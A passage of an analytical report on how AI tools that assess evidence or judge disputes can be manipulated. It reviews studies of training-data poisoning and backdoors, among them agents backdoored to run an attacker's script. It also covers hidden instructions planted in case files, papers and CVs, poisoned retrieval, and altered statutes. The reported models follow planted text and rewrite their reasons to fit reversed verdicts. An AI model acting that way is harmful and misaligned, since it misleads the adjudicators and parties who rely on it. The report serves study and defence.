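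The number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data because ordinary text never contains the trigger, so no clean examples compete with the poisoned ones. In the simplified model of Halder and colleagues, each training example affects one feature, chosen at random. If there are about as many features as examples, most features receive no poisoned examples and a few receive one. If examples greatly outnumber features, each feature receives many clean and poisoned examples, random variation averages out, and the share of poisoned examples determines the result. A trigger is an extreme case, a feature that only the attacker's examples affect.

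A belief should be harder to change when honest documents also discuss it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested such a belief in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They poisoned models with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and used no trigger. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the data, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's company. They report the results by share, but multiplying each share by the size of the training set allows comparisons between models that received similar amounts of poison.

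| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference for the attacker's company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

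A tenfold increase in clean text made little difference, even for a belief with no trigger. This independently supports counting poisoned documents rather than measuring their share of the training data. However, the larger model may learn more from each example, which would hide any dilution, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects. Souly and colleagues could separate them for their smaller models because they varied the amount of text while keeping model size fixed. The result may also depend on repetition, because Graf and colleagues built all the poison for each pair of companies from 40 short texts repeated many times, which helps a model memorise them.

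### Whether the effect survives later training

Before releasing a pretrained model as a product, developers fine-tune it on example conversations, then usually train it on pairs of answers where people have marked which one they prefer, and may later reward it for completing tasks. These stages are called post-training. If post-training reliably removed the effects of poisoned data, the 250-document result would matter much less.

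Early experiments mostly found that further training weakened or removed the effects of poisoning. In Pythia, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training, though they did not test the full process a commercial developer would use. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean conversations, the preference for the attacker's company faded, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept about 14%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning 2% of the examples. The trigger worked more than 90% of the time until clean preference training deactivated it.

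Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got the opposite result. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn each into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. They designed the backdoor to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, and they tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the user's request might supply.

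With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on 92.7% of tasks with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. The effect grew with model size, as the file-path rate was only 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. Preference training left the effect almost unchanged. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general tests (58.5% versus 58.3% at the largest size) and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

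These percentages count an attack on a task as successful if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who needs to break into only one of many computers, but a litigant usually gets one decision per case. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, an 8% chance per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure.

The attack's success depended heavily on how Hu and colleagues wrote the poison. When they used sample conversations in which a user supplies the trigger and an assistant replies with the command, post-training removed most of the effect, leaving a success rate of 3.2% with the file-path trigger. The 92.7% rate came from ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a changelog or a forum answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training replaces conversational habits but does not correct false claims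 the model has learned. If the same holds for the tribunal, fake hearing transcripts would be less of a concern than web pages claiming that adjudicators give no weight to some type of survey, but nobody has tested this.

They also tested lower doses in the largest model, using the rare string. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about half a million documents, the finished agent ran the command on 20% of tasks. At 0.01% it did so on 0.8%, and at 0.0005% on 1.4%. The lowest dose was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. Each figure comes from a single run, and the small percentages are noisy. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive post-training, but not that a few hundred documents are enough to create one that does. All three sizes of model also trained on the same amount of text, so the results can't show whether the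 number of poisoned documents or their share of the text matters.

Findings on whether backdoors survive post-training may differ because the training did not always cover the behaviour that the backdoor affected. Clean preference training directly changes how a model answers people, and in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* the backdoor affected the quality of those answers. Hu and colleagues used preference data consisting of conversations about safety, which have little to do with running commands. To remove a backdoor this way, a developer would need clean examples of the behaviour it affects, and may not know which behaviour that is.

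### Medical misinformation

In January 2025 *Nature Medicine* published an experiment by Alber and colleagues, from Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they put medical misinformation, which is harder to notice than gibberish, into 0.001% of a language model's training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to provoke them, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The review describes the attack as cheap and technically simple.

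The share was about six times the 0.00016% that the 250 documents made up for the largest model in the gibberish experiment, but the effect was far weaker. This is consistent with the difference between the tasks, since the misinformation had no trigger and had to compete with all the accurate medical information in the training data. A rise of 4.8% would rarely affect any one patient, but it could affect many if doctors used the model widely.

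Unsurprisingly, the benchmarks missed the damage. If 2% of the questions in a medical examination concern the poisoned topics, and the model's accuracy on those falls by 20 percentage points, its overall score falls by 0.4 points. On an examination of 1,000 questions with a score near 80%, chance alone can easily move the score by more than a point. To find the damage, a test would have to concentrate on the poisoned topics, which only the attacker knows.

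Benchmarks can also miss poisoning at the fine-tuning stage. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that poisoned examples barely lowered scores on medical benchmarks but noticeably shifted the model's parameters, which an inspector might be able to detect. Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. It works because medicine has large databases of accepted facts, but no such database exists for whether the householder's slates were already loose.

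### Getting bad text into the training data

In all these experiments the researchers put the poisoned data in the training set themselves. An outsider has to find a way to get it there, and in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two. An attacker could buy expired web domains that a published dataset still listed, or edit Wikipedia shortly before someone copied it for training, so that the copy would include the change even if volunteers soon reversed it. As Souly and colleagues summarise the estimate, an attacker might alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open training set.

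Newer training sets depend less on Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, a successor, it makes up 0.067% of documents, and nearly all the rest come from general web crawls. Graf and colleagues therefore looked at comments that strangers can leave on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, replaced existing comments in the saved copies with their own text, and ran the pages through the processing used for Dolma 3. Of all the pages, 3.4% had comments. The inserted text survived conversion to plain text on 71.9% of those, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplied together,

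0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

so an attempt on a random page would reach the training set about 0.13% of the time. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages. Most of those have no comments, and an attacker who could pick out the pages that do would need only about 6,300 successful posts, which is within reach of automated software.

That estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. Graf and colleagues did not post on live websites, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would stop. The comments also averaged only 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain roughly a thirtieth as much text as the 250 poisoned documents in Souly's experiment. Some developers now have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, it removed gibberish but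 kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Plausible false claims are therefore more likely to reach the model than the gibberish used in Souly's experiment.

Anthropic argues that publishing the 250-document result helps defenders more than attackers, because the main difficulty for an attacker is getting any page into a training set at all, and an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make it longer. This argument is persuasive when the attacker owns a website. It is less persuasive when the attacker posts comments, since they cannot make each comment much longer and will want to know how many are enough.

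### Laboratory models and commercial ones

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters. Commercial developers train larger models on more text, and seldom disclose which text they use, how they filter it or in what order the model receives it. According to Hu and colleagues, many now add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how poison fares in it. Extrapolating from small models is risky because the trends conflict. Larger models had a stronger backdoor after post-training in Hu and colleagues' experiments but a weaker brand preference in those of Graf and colleagues.

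Academic researchers can measure each attack and try again with a better one, an advantage real attackers lack. An attacker who posts comments this year may wait a long time for a model trained on them and cannot tell in advance which developer will collect them. But researchers usually publish one general-purpose attack, while someone with money at stake could study a single supplier for years. Success rates against a commercial model could therefore be higher or lower than those measured in the laboratory.

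The language-model experiments counted gibberish, German sentences, brand preferences, harmful answers and commands, but none measured a verdict change rate. Fine-tuning on a small archive is closest to the tribunal's situation, and an insurer that appears hundreds of times could realistically poison a few hundred records there. But Souly and colleagues wrote both the requests and the answers in their poisoned examples, while the insurer could carry out only a clean-label attack, which would probably be weaker.

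The tribunal's builder could measure how much weaker. It has the archive, and fine-tuning a model on 1,500 awards takes little compute compared with pretraining. It could add an odd phrase to the insurer's surveys in 10, 50 or 250 cases that the insurer rightly won, retrain the tool each time, and count how many decisions in other cases change when the phrase appears.

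## Experiments that hide instructions in documents

A litigant can influence the tribunal's AI tool without altering its training data, by filing a document that contains a hidden command. Researchers have tested this on AI systems that assess court cases, scientific papers, job applications and other models' answers. Most report how often the model followed the hidden command, but few report how often the verdict changed.

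### Why a model can follow a document it is assessing

A language model reads the builder's instructions, the case file and the question as one run of text. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it, so a sentence in the insurer's survey can affect the answer in the same way as a sentence from the builder.

Developers add markers that show where a document begins and ends, and they train models to give the builder's text priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learned the priority from examples, so it usually follows it but nothing enforces it. A programmer can send a database a command and a surname separately, so that the database won't run the surname even if it reads like a command. Current language models have no such separation. Torrielli (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, argues that training a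 model to follow instructions more precisely also makes it more likely to follow the wrong ones.

People miss hidden instructions because they look at the page, while the model receives the text that software extracts from the file. White words on a white background are invisible to a human adjudicator but still reach the model. Software can screen for invisible text, but an instruction can also be printed visibly in an appendix that nobody reads.

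### A false registry note in human-rights cases

*Cited but Not Consulted*, by Saisab Sadhu and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the tribunal's situation, the one with the fake registry note. The researchers used 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, half of them with a violation of Article 8, which protects private and family life. Five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters read the facts, reasoned step by step, named the legal authority they relied on and gave a verdict. The researchers then added the note, which directed the model to find a violation whatever the facts. As a control, they reworded the question without changing its meaning.

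| Model | Gave the verdict the note demanded | Verdict differed from the model's own | Verdict differed after harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.2% | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.4% | 18.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The first column of percentages shows compliance and the second shows the verdict change rate. Llama-3-8B looks the most vulnerable by compliance but the least vulnerable by verdict change.

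The relevant measure for a party who expects to lose is the share of otherwise unfavourable verdicts that the note reverses. Without the note, Llama-3-8B found a violation in about four-fifths of cases, which left only five or six verdicts to reverse, and the note reversed nearly all of them. Qwen3-14B had about 15 such verdicts, and the note reversed roughly half. These estimates assume that nearly all the changes went the way the note demanded. Llama-3-8B had the lowest verdict change rate, but by this measure it gave the least protection to a respondent with a good case.

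Some of the changes may also be noise. The percentages for Llama-3-8B correspond to five changed verdicts with the note and four after harmless rewording. The counts were six and five for Gemma, and nine and seven for Llama-3.1-8B. Only the two Qwen models showed a clear excess, at 12 against four and eight against four. Changes caused by the note should favour the party that planted it, while random changes can favour either side, so counting the changes in each direction would show how much that party gained.

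Sadhu and colleagues base their main claim on comparing compliance with how often the verdict changed when they asked about an unrelated article of the Convention instead (31.0% to 58.6% of cases). The comparison is uneven because compliance includes verdicts that did not change. When they counted only changed verdicts for both the note and the switch of article, the note had more effect in just one model, Qwen3-8B.

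With so few cases, the rates are imprecise. The true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 37% for Llama-3-8B (measured at 18.5%) and between about 26% and 59% for Qwen3-8B (measured at 41.4%), so even the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table may not reflect a real difference. The researchers tested only one note, one article and one random seed. Without the note, Llama-3-8B was right in 48.1% of the cases it answered, which is close to chance. Its susceptibility is therefore weak evidence of how a larger model that can tell a strong case from a weak one would respond.

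### AI peer review

Experiments on peer review have much larger samples. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, hid instructions in 100 computer science papers from before November 2022, when chatbots were not yet widely used. They uploaded the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini through the ordinary web pages, as a reviewer might, and completed 5,600 runs. ChatGPT followed the instructions in 78% of runs and Gemini in 86%. The rates varied with the type of instruction.

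| Hidden instruction | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Write a favourable review | 92.9% | 85.6% |
| Write a harsh review | 52.8% | 79.0% |
| Refuse to write a review | 80.3% | 89.8% |
| Insert a particular phrase | 90.3% | 88.8% |

A chatbot would hardly ever refuse or insert the chosen phrase by itself, so the rate at which it follows those two instructions is close to a measure of the text's effect. A favourable review is weaker evidence, because chatbots tend to write one anyway. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden instruction that authors had put in real preprints and could not conclude that it worked, because the model praised the paper without it. The model also listed weaknesses despite being instructed not to. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports acceptance rates of up to 100% with simple hidden instructions, but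 many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without any.

Hidden instructions can also raise a paper's rating. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden request for praise raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by about 0.35 points, to 7.21, and barely changed the topics that the reviews discussed. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) quotes an earlier result in which ratings rose from 5.34 to 7.99. The manipulated ratings were fairly close, and much of the difference in effect came from the models' different starting ratings.

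The harsh reviews are more relevant to a tribunal because they go against the chatbots' usual tendency. The 79.0% for Gemini suggests that hidden text can overcome that tendency. But Torrielli and colleagues compared the chatbots' reviews with human ones, so their results can't show what each chatbot would have written about the untouched paper. They also measured tone on a scale from −1 to 1. Human reviews averaged 0.827 for accepted papers and 0.816 for rejected ones, so tone is a poor guide to whether a paper would be accepted. Even so, the drop to −0.007 in Gemini's harsh reviews is too large to dismiss.

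In both experiments, the position of the hidden instruction affected how well it worked. Torrielli reports that instructions at the start of a paper worked more often than those at the end, by 13.6 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10.0 for Gemini. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* found that instructions had the strongest effect at the edges of the document, and that repeating them had almost no benefit.

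### Job applications

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four larger and more recent models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The models had to shortlist a candidate only if the CV showed every mandatory qualification. The researchers wrote three kinds of instruction and placed them at the top, middle or end of invented CVs.

The bluntest kind claimed that a manager had already chosen the candidate and told the model to mark every requirement as met. Another claimed that someone with authority had waived the missing requirements. The most subtle kind described the screening as preliminary and told the model to accept related experience as sufficient because someone would check any gaps later. It did not ask for a particular outcome. At the tribunal, the equivalent would be a sentence in a survey asking the tool to treat photographs as enough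 proof at this stage. A filter that looks for commands would have difficulty distinguishing that sentence from an ordinary argument about the standard of proof.

Without protection, three of the four models frequently complied. Roy and colleagues also examined 2,191 comparisons in which the model's ordinary decision was not the one the attacker wanted. The decision changed in 93 of them, or 4.2%. The rate was 7.9% for MiniMax, 4.6% for Nemotron, 3.8% for DeepSeek and 1.3% for GPT-OSS. These comparisons also include requests typed by staff without the authority to make them, so 4.2% is not the rate for an unprotected CV. It is still more useful than the compliance rate because it excludes candidates whom the model would have shortlisted anyway.

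Leniency may explain part of the compliance. In a separate experiment on the same models, the researchers removed three required qualifications from CVs for 14 jobs. This made Nemotron less likely to shortlist the CV for only two of the jobs, compared with 12 for DeepSeek and 11 for GPT-OSS. A model that shortlists unqualified candidates will appear to obey any instruction to shortlist them. The explanation is uncertain because the models made their decisions in different settings in the two experiments.

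In all 93 reversed decisions, the model's justification contained a new fault, such as recording a missing qualification as present. Only eight of the 2,098 unchanged decisions had a new fault. An adjudicator who compared the tool's reasons with the file could therefore have found a fault in every reversed case. Reading the reasons alone might not be enough, because the model sometimes altered them to fit the new decision.

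### Statutes, scores and rankings

The verdict change rate can also make an attack look more successful than it was. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, asked GPT-5.2 which articles of Chinese criminal law applied to a set of facts. They appended text that cited an invented legal authority, demanded a verdict, gave the model a new role or imitated the format of a finished answer. They report that the answer changed in all but 5.7% of cases, while the attack succeeded in 56%.

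The 56% covers only cases in which GPT-5.2 had the complete list of articles right before the attack. The researchers also report that it was right both before and after in 0.82% of all cases. If 44% of the initially correct answers survived, then

0.82% / 0.44 ≈ 1.9%

so the success rate describes about one case in 50. In the others the answer was wrong from the start.

The 5.7% covers all cases, so taken literally, 94.3% of answers changed. But each answer may list several articles, and adding or dropping one counts as a change even if the attacker gains nothing from it. A model may also give a different list when it reads the same facts twice. Running the untouched cases a second time would show how much of the 94.3% to attribute to the attack.

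Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, studied AI judges, models that score or rank answers written by other models. They gave each judge a deliberately poor answer with added text designed to make the judge favour it. The most effective attack combined several simple tricks and beat attacks that used optimisation to search for the best wording. Across four judges assessing translations, it succeeded 94.55% of the time when the judge scored a single answer and 51.06% when the judge chose between the poor answer and a good one.

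For single answers, the researchers counted any rise in the score that exceeded the real improvement in the text, so a move from two to three out of ten could count as a success. For pairs, they counted how often the judge failed to choose the good answer, without subtracting the failures that would have occurred without an attack. Neither figure therefore measures how often the attack changed a verdict. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first answer would fail half the time with no attack, which makes 51.06% hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for clean answers.

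Averaged over three attacks, judges failed to choose the good answer in 74.0% of comparisons of code summaries, but in only 28% to 31% of those that involved logic, mathematics or factual knowledge. In mathematics, the failure rate ranged from 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% for Mistral-7B. If the pattern across tasks carries over to the tribunal, hidden text would affect judgments of the surveyor's credibility more than checks of an invoice's arithmetic.

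### Warnings and newer models

A builder might counter these attacks by telling the tool to treat documents as evidence and never as a source of instructions. The best support for this approach comes from the hiring experiment, in which Roy and colleagues observed no successful attacks on GPT-OSS after such a warning. MiniMax and DeepSeek improved greatly when the researchers combined the warning with datamarking, which replaces the spaces in a CV with a special character to mark all of its text as coming from the CV. In the best cases, protection cut compliance with the hidden instructions from about 96% to below 6%. But Nemotron kept following them despite the warning and the marks.

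Other experiments found almost no benefit from defensive prompts. When Li and colleagues added a warning to the judges' instructions, attacks on translation scores succeeded 61.8% of the time, compared with 59.7% without the warning. Marking the boundaries of the answer did not help either. Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to separate the facts of the case from adversarial instructions, but the attack success rate fell only from 56% to 54%. The share of unchanged answers also fell, from 5.7% to 4.0%.

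Part of the disagreement may be due to the models, since many of the judges Li and colleagues tested were older and had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their measure may also contribute. If an attack would raise a score from three to ten but a warning limits it to four, the measure still counts the attack as a success, although the warning prevented most of the damage. Neither explanation accounts for the result for GPT-5.2, a recent model that resisted poorly, but that comparison is weak because the task was difficult and very few answers were initially correct.

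The user's question may matter as much as the warning. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* describes an informal test in which hidden requests for praise had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. An adjudicator who asks the tool for the weaknesses in each side's case may therefore get some protection, though one person's trial is weak evidence.

Torrielli claims more strongly that telling a model to ignore embedded instructions does not work, because the model receives the warning and the attack through the same channel. As a general claim, this conflicts with the results for GPT-OSS, which also receives everything as a single stream of text. Nobody can guarantee resistance without a boundary between instructions and document text, but training and careful formatting can make failures much rarer.

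OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the newest model in these experiments, did well on a related test. In *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, Liu (2026) wrote 200 answers that mentioned the correct number but gave a wrong one as final. The judge had to mark only the final number. Liu then added a single colon to each answer. GPT-6 Sol accepted none of the wrong answers in the 196 cases with complete results. Jev, a model built to make such decisions, accepted two of the 200 before Liu added the colon and 52 after.

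Jev failed only when the software sorted the parts of the request alphabetically, which put the candidate's answer before the question. In the original order, it rejected every wrong answer, with or without the colon. It passed all the basic accuracy checks in both orders, so a builder who relied on those checks would have missed the problem. GPT-6 Sol resisted this formatting trick, but because the colon is not an instruction, the result does not show how it would treat a false registry note.

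Evidence from 2026 also suggests that some products in everyday use still follow hidden text. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that organisers of a large machine learning conference used such text to catch hundreds of reviewers who were misusing language models. This does not give a success rate, because reviewers whose chatbots ignored the text would have gone unnoticed. Such a trap also only has to make the chatbot leave a telltale sign in the review, which is less demanding than making it reverse the review's conclusion.

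Most of these experiments used fixed instructions, and Roy and colleagues note that they did not test attackers who adapt. An insurer that rehearses against the same model would use its best attempt, which may have a success rate well above the average for the wordings a researcher chose.

Partial resistance is still valuable because it reduces the temptation to insert hidden text. Suppose £14,000 is at stake, inserting the text costs nothing, and a party caught doing so loses £20,000. If the text reverses 75% of unfavourable decisions, it is worth £10,500 on average, and the tribunal would have to catch more than half of the attempts to deter it. If the text reverses 4.2%, it is worth £588, and catching 3% is enough.

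## Experiments with false, selective or poor evidence

The tribunal's tool reads an area of forty square metres from the roofer's inflated invoice, looks up the price of slate and multiplies the two correctly. The award is wrong because the tool relies on the inflated area. Removing instructions from the file would not help, since the invoice contains none, and a model that never followed instructions in documents would still use the figure.

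*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) describes attacks that present a false answer as a correction or an update, in the same form as an honest one. A tool that ignored every correction and update would resist these attacks, but it would also miss real changes, such as a new price for slate.

### False passages in retrieved material

PoisonedRAG, an attack from 2024, set the pattern for later attacks that corrupt the material a system looks up. The attacker adds false passages to the collection. The search software must select each passage for the question, and the passage must then sway the model's answer. Such software usually converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, so a passage on the right subject has a good chance of being selected. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) gives PoisonedRAG's success rate as 90%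 on standard sets of questions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted passages persist across queries. This makes the method suitable for propaganda aimed at chatbots as well.

An attack's overall success rate is the share of questions for which the software selects the attacker's passage, multiplied by the share of those in which the model relies on it. If the software finds a false slate price in half of the relevant disputes and the tool relies on it in 90% of those, the attack succeeds in 45% of the disputes.

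Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, inserted only one document for each question, whereas PoisonedRAG could insert several passages. Each document gave the accepted answer, claimed that later findings had overturned it, and attributed the false answer to various authorities. Their example names the wrong actor for a part in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of three standard sets. The models gave the attacker's answer to 86–91% of questions in the first set, 74–80% in the second and 61–63% in the third. Because a model would rarely choose that particular wrong answer without the attack, these rates should be close to verdict change rates.

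The collections were tiny, however. For the first set of questions, the software searched the 100 false documents and between 115 and 127 of the 2.7 million genuine passages in the full collection, so nearly half of the material was false. The results are much better evidence of whether a false document misleads a model than of whether the software would find it in a realistic archive. Success was lowest with the largest collection, which had 9,139 genuine passages. Competition from genuine passages may explain this, but the questions were also different.

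Two other papers suggest that attacks do worse in working systems. *Confundo* (2026) points out that such systems do not store documents word for word, and reports that slight rephrasing could halve an attack's success. *DisarmRAG* (2025) reports that instructions to scrutinise retrieved text cut the average success of earlier attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. Both papers also propose stronger attacks, which gave the researchers a reason to show the weaknesses of older ones.

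*DisarmRAG* attributes the drop to models comparing the retrieved text with information from their training. A model may be able to make this comparison for the cast of a famous film, but not for the number of slates a roofer laid on a particular job.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Early experiments suggested that models rely more on what they learned in training than on a document that contradicts it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which researchers swapped names in passages and the models still tended to give the answer they had learned in training. A 2024 study attributed this to the crudeness of the swaps, and found that models readily accepted contrary evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

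*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured the conflict with 3,629 questions about news events. Each model answered each question first without a passage, then with one that supported either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. Both kinds of passage were written in the same news style and were similar in length. The ordinary instruction let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge. A second instruction told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from the passage or decline. The table shows how often models repeated the wrong answer from a false passage.

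| Model | Events before training ended, ordinary instruction | Same events, told to check | Events after training ended, ordinary instruction | Same events, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
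| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

A dispute over a householder's roof resembles the questions about later events, because no model learned the facts in training. Without a passage, the models answered at most 10% of those questions correctly, so they knew almost nothing that could contradict a false passage. However, the experiment gave them only one passage at a time. In a dispute, an opponent's survey that contradicted the invoice would give the tribunal's tool a reason to doubt the invoice.

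For the earlier events, telling models to check the passage made every model more likely to repeat the false claim. A plausible falsehood can survive a check for coherence, and under the instruction the model is then supposed to prefer it to a correct memory. Lai and Huang separated the two parts of the instruction on 902 questions about later events. Giving the passage priority led to more false answers, and adding the check to that rule reduced the number. Another instruction warned about misleading passages and told the model to prefer its own knowledge. For the earlier events, it restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the checking instruction, and it changed accuracy on true passages by less than a percentage point.

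Scrutiny probably helped in *DisarmRAG* and backfired in *FutureBench* because it works when the model has relevant knowledge and permission to rely on it. A model has no such knowledge of the facts of a dispute, so if it treats the evidence as suspect, it can only decline to answer. When Claude 3.7 followed the checking instruction on later events, it stopped repeating the false claim in 247 answers, but 243 of those became refusals. Its accuracy on true passages also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%. In a tribunal, declining to find a fact usually means deciding against the party who has to prove it, so a tool that treats all evidence as suspect would favour the insurer.

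### Misleading legal authority

A model learns some law in training, but it should follow a statute's text over its memory because statutes change. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions, written with the help of a language model, about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered with no documents, with the genuine legal texts, and with versions in which a model had altered details such as dates or scope. The altered texts never stated the wrong answer outright, and the instructions allowed the models to discount anything that seemed misleading.

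| Model | Correct with no documents | Correct with genuine law | Correct with altered law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Six of the seven models scored below 25% on the altered law, which is what guessing among four options would score, so the text had led them to particular wrong answers. The drop in score from genuine to altered law also gives a minimum for the verdict change rate. Gemini's score fell by 83.5 percentage points, so at least 83.5% of its answers changed from right to wrong. For Llama, the minimum is 36.2%.

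In a separate test on GPT-OSS 20B, altering a fifth of the legal text caused most of the loss in accuracy. Accuracy was 35.7% with a fifth of the text altered and 14.8% with all of it altered, so a forger would not need to rewrite a whole statute to mislead the model.

Molfetta and colleagues' results only loosely support their conclusion that larger models defer more to false authority. Llama resisted best, but it also made the least use of genuine law, so some of its resistance may be due to poor reading. Contrary to this conclusion, Qwen's larger model did slightly better than its smaller one. The researchers also argue that the problem is worse in law than in medicine, but five of the seven models scored between 11% and 19% on medical questions with misleading background. The other two, both GPT-OSS models, scored just over 50%.

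A lawyer who had only the altered statute might do no better, because nothing in the text reveals the change. The tool needs the official text, which the tribunal should supply rather than a party.

### Fake citations, tone and length

Parties can also misuse authority by citing a source that does not exist. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared AI judges that choose the better of two answers to a question. In one test, the weaker answer included an invented reference to a book, a quotation or a web page. This changed about 30% of the verdicts of every generative judge (one built on a model that writes text), including Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning. The figures were slightly lower for models built only to make decisions, such as Jev. The versions with quotations are unreliable, because an audit found that 94% of them did not preserve the substance of the original answer.

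The 30% is an upper estimate of what the party citing the source would gain, since it includes changes in the other direction and changes by chance. The judges were also choosing between answers to general questions. In a legal dispute, the opponent could look up the citation and tell the tribunal that it does not exist.

The same judges were much better at resisting commands. Subramanian told them all to ignore claims about grading, then added a note to the wrong answer saying that the answer had been verified and should win. Among the generative judges from major developers, the note reversed between 0.4% and 2.3% of correct verdicts. Their accuracy often rose (from 74.6% to 88.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5), apparently because they treated the note as a sign of a bad answer. This contrasts with earlier experiments in which warnings made almost no difference. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller generative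 judge, reversed 77.3% of its correct verdicts despite the warning.

The gain in accuracy depends on the note always being attached to the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a note would have scored perfectly. If an insurer could secretly add such a note to a survey that a householder then filed, the tool would count the note against her.

An invented reference is harder for a judge to resist than a command because good answers also contain references. A judge that cannot look up the source cannot tell whether it is real, and a warning to ignore commands does not cover invented references.

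Tone had an even larger effect. Rewriting the better answer to sound angry, fearful or sad changed between 58% and 91% of the generative judges' verdicts. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the judges under test, also checked whether the rewrites preserved the substance of the answers. The results barely changed when Subramanian kept only the rewrites that passed both checks. A householder who writes angrily about her ruined roof could therefore be at a disadvantage against an insurer whose letters are calm. Emotion may also help a party, since *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that emotional statements by defendants could either help or hurt them with simulated AI jurors. The jurors' early impressions also tended to persist, which would favour whichever party the tool reads first.

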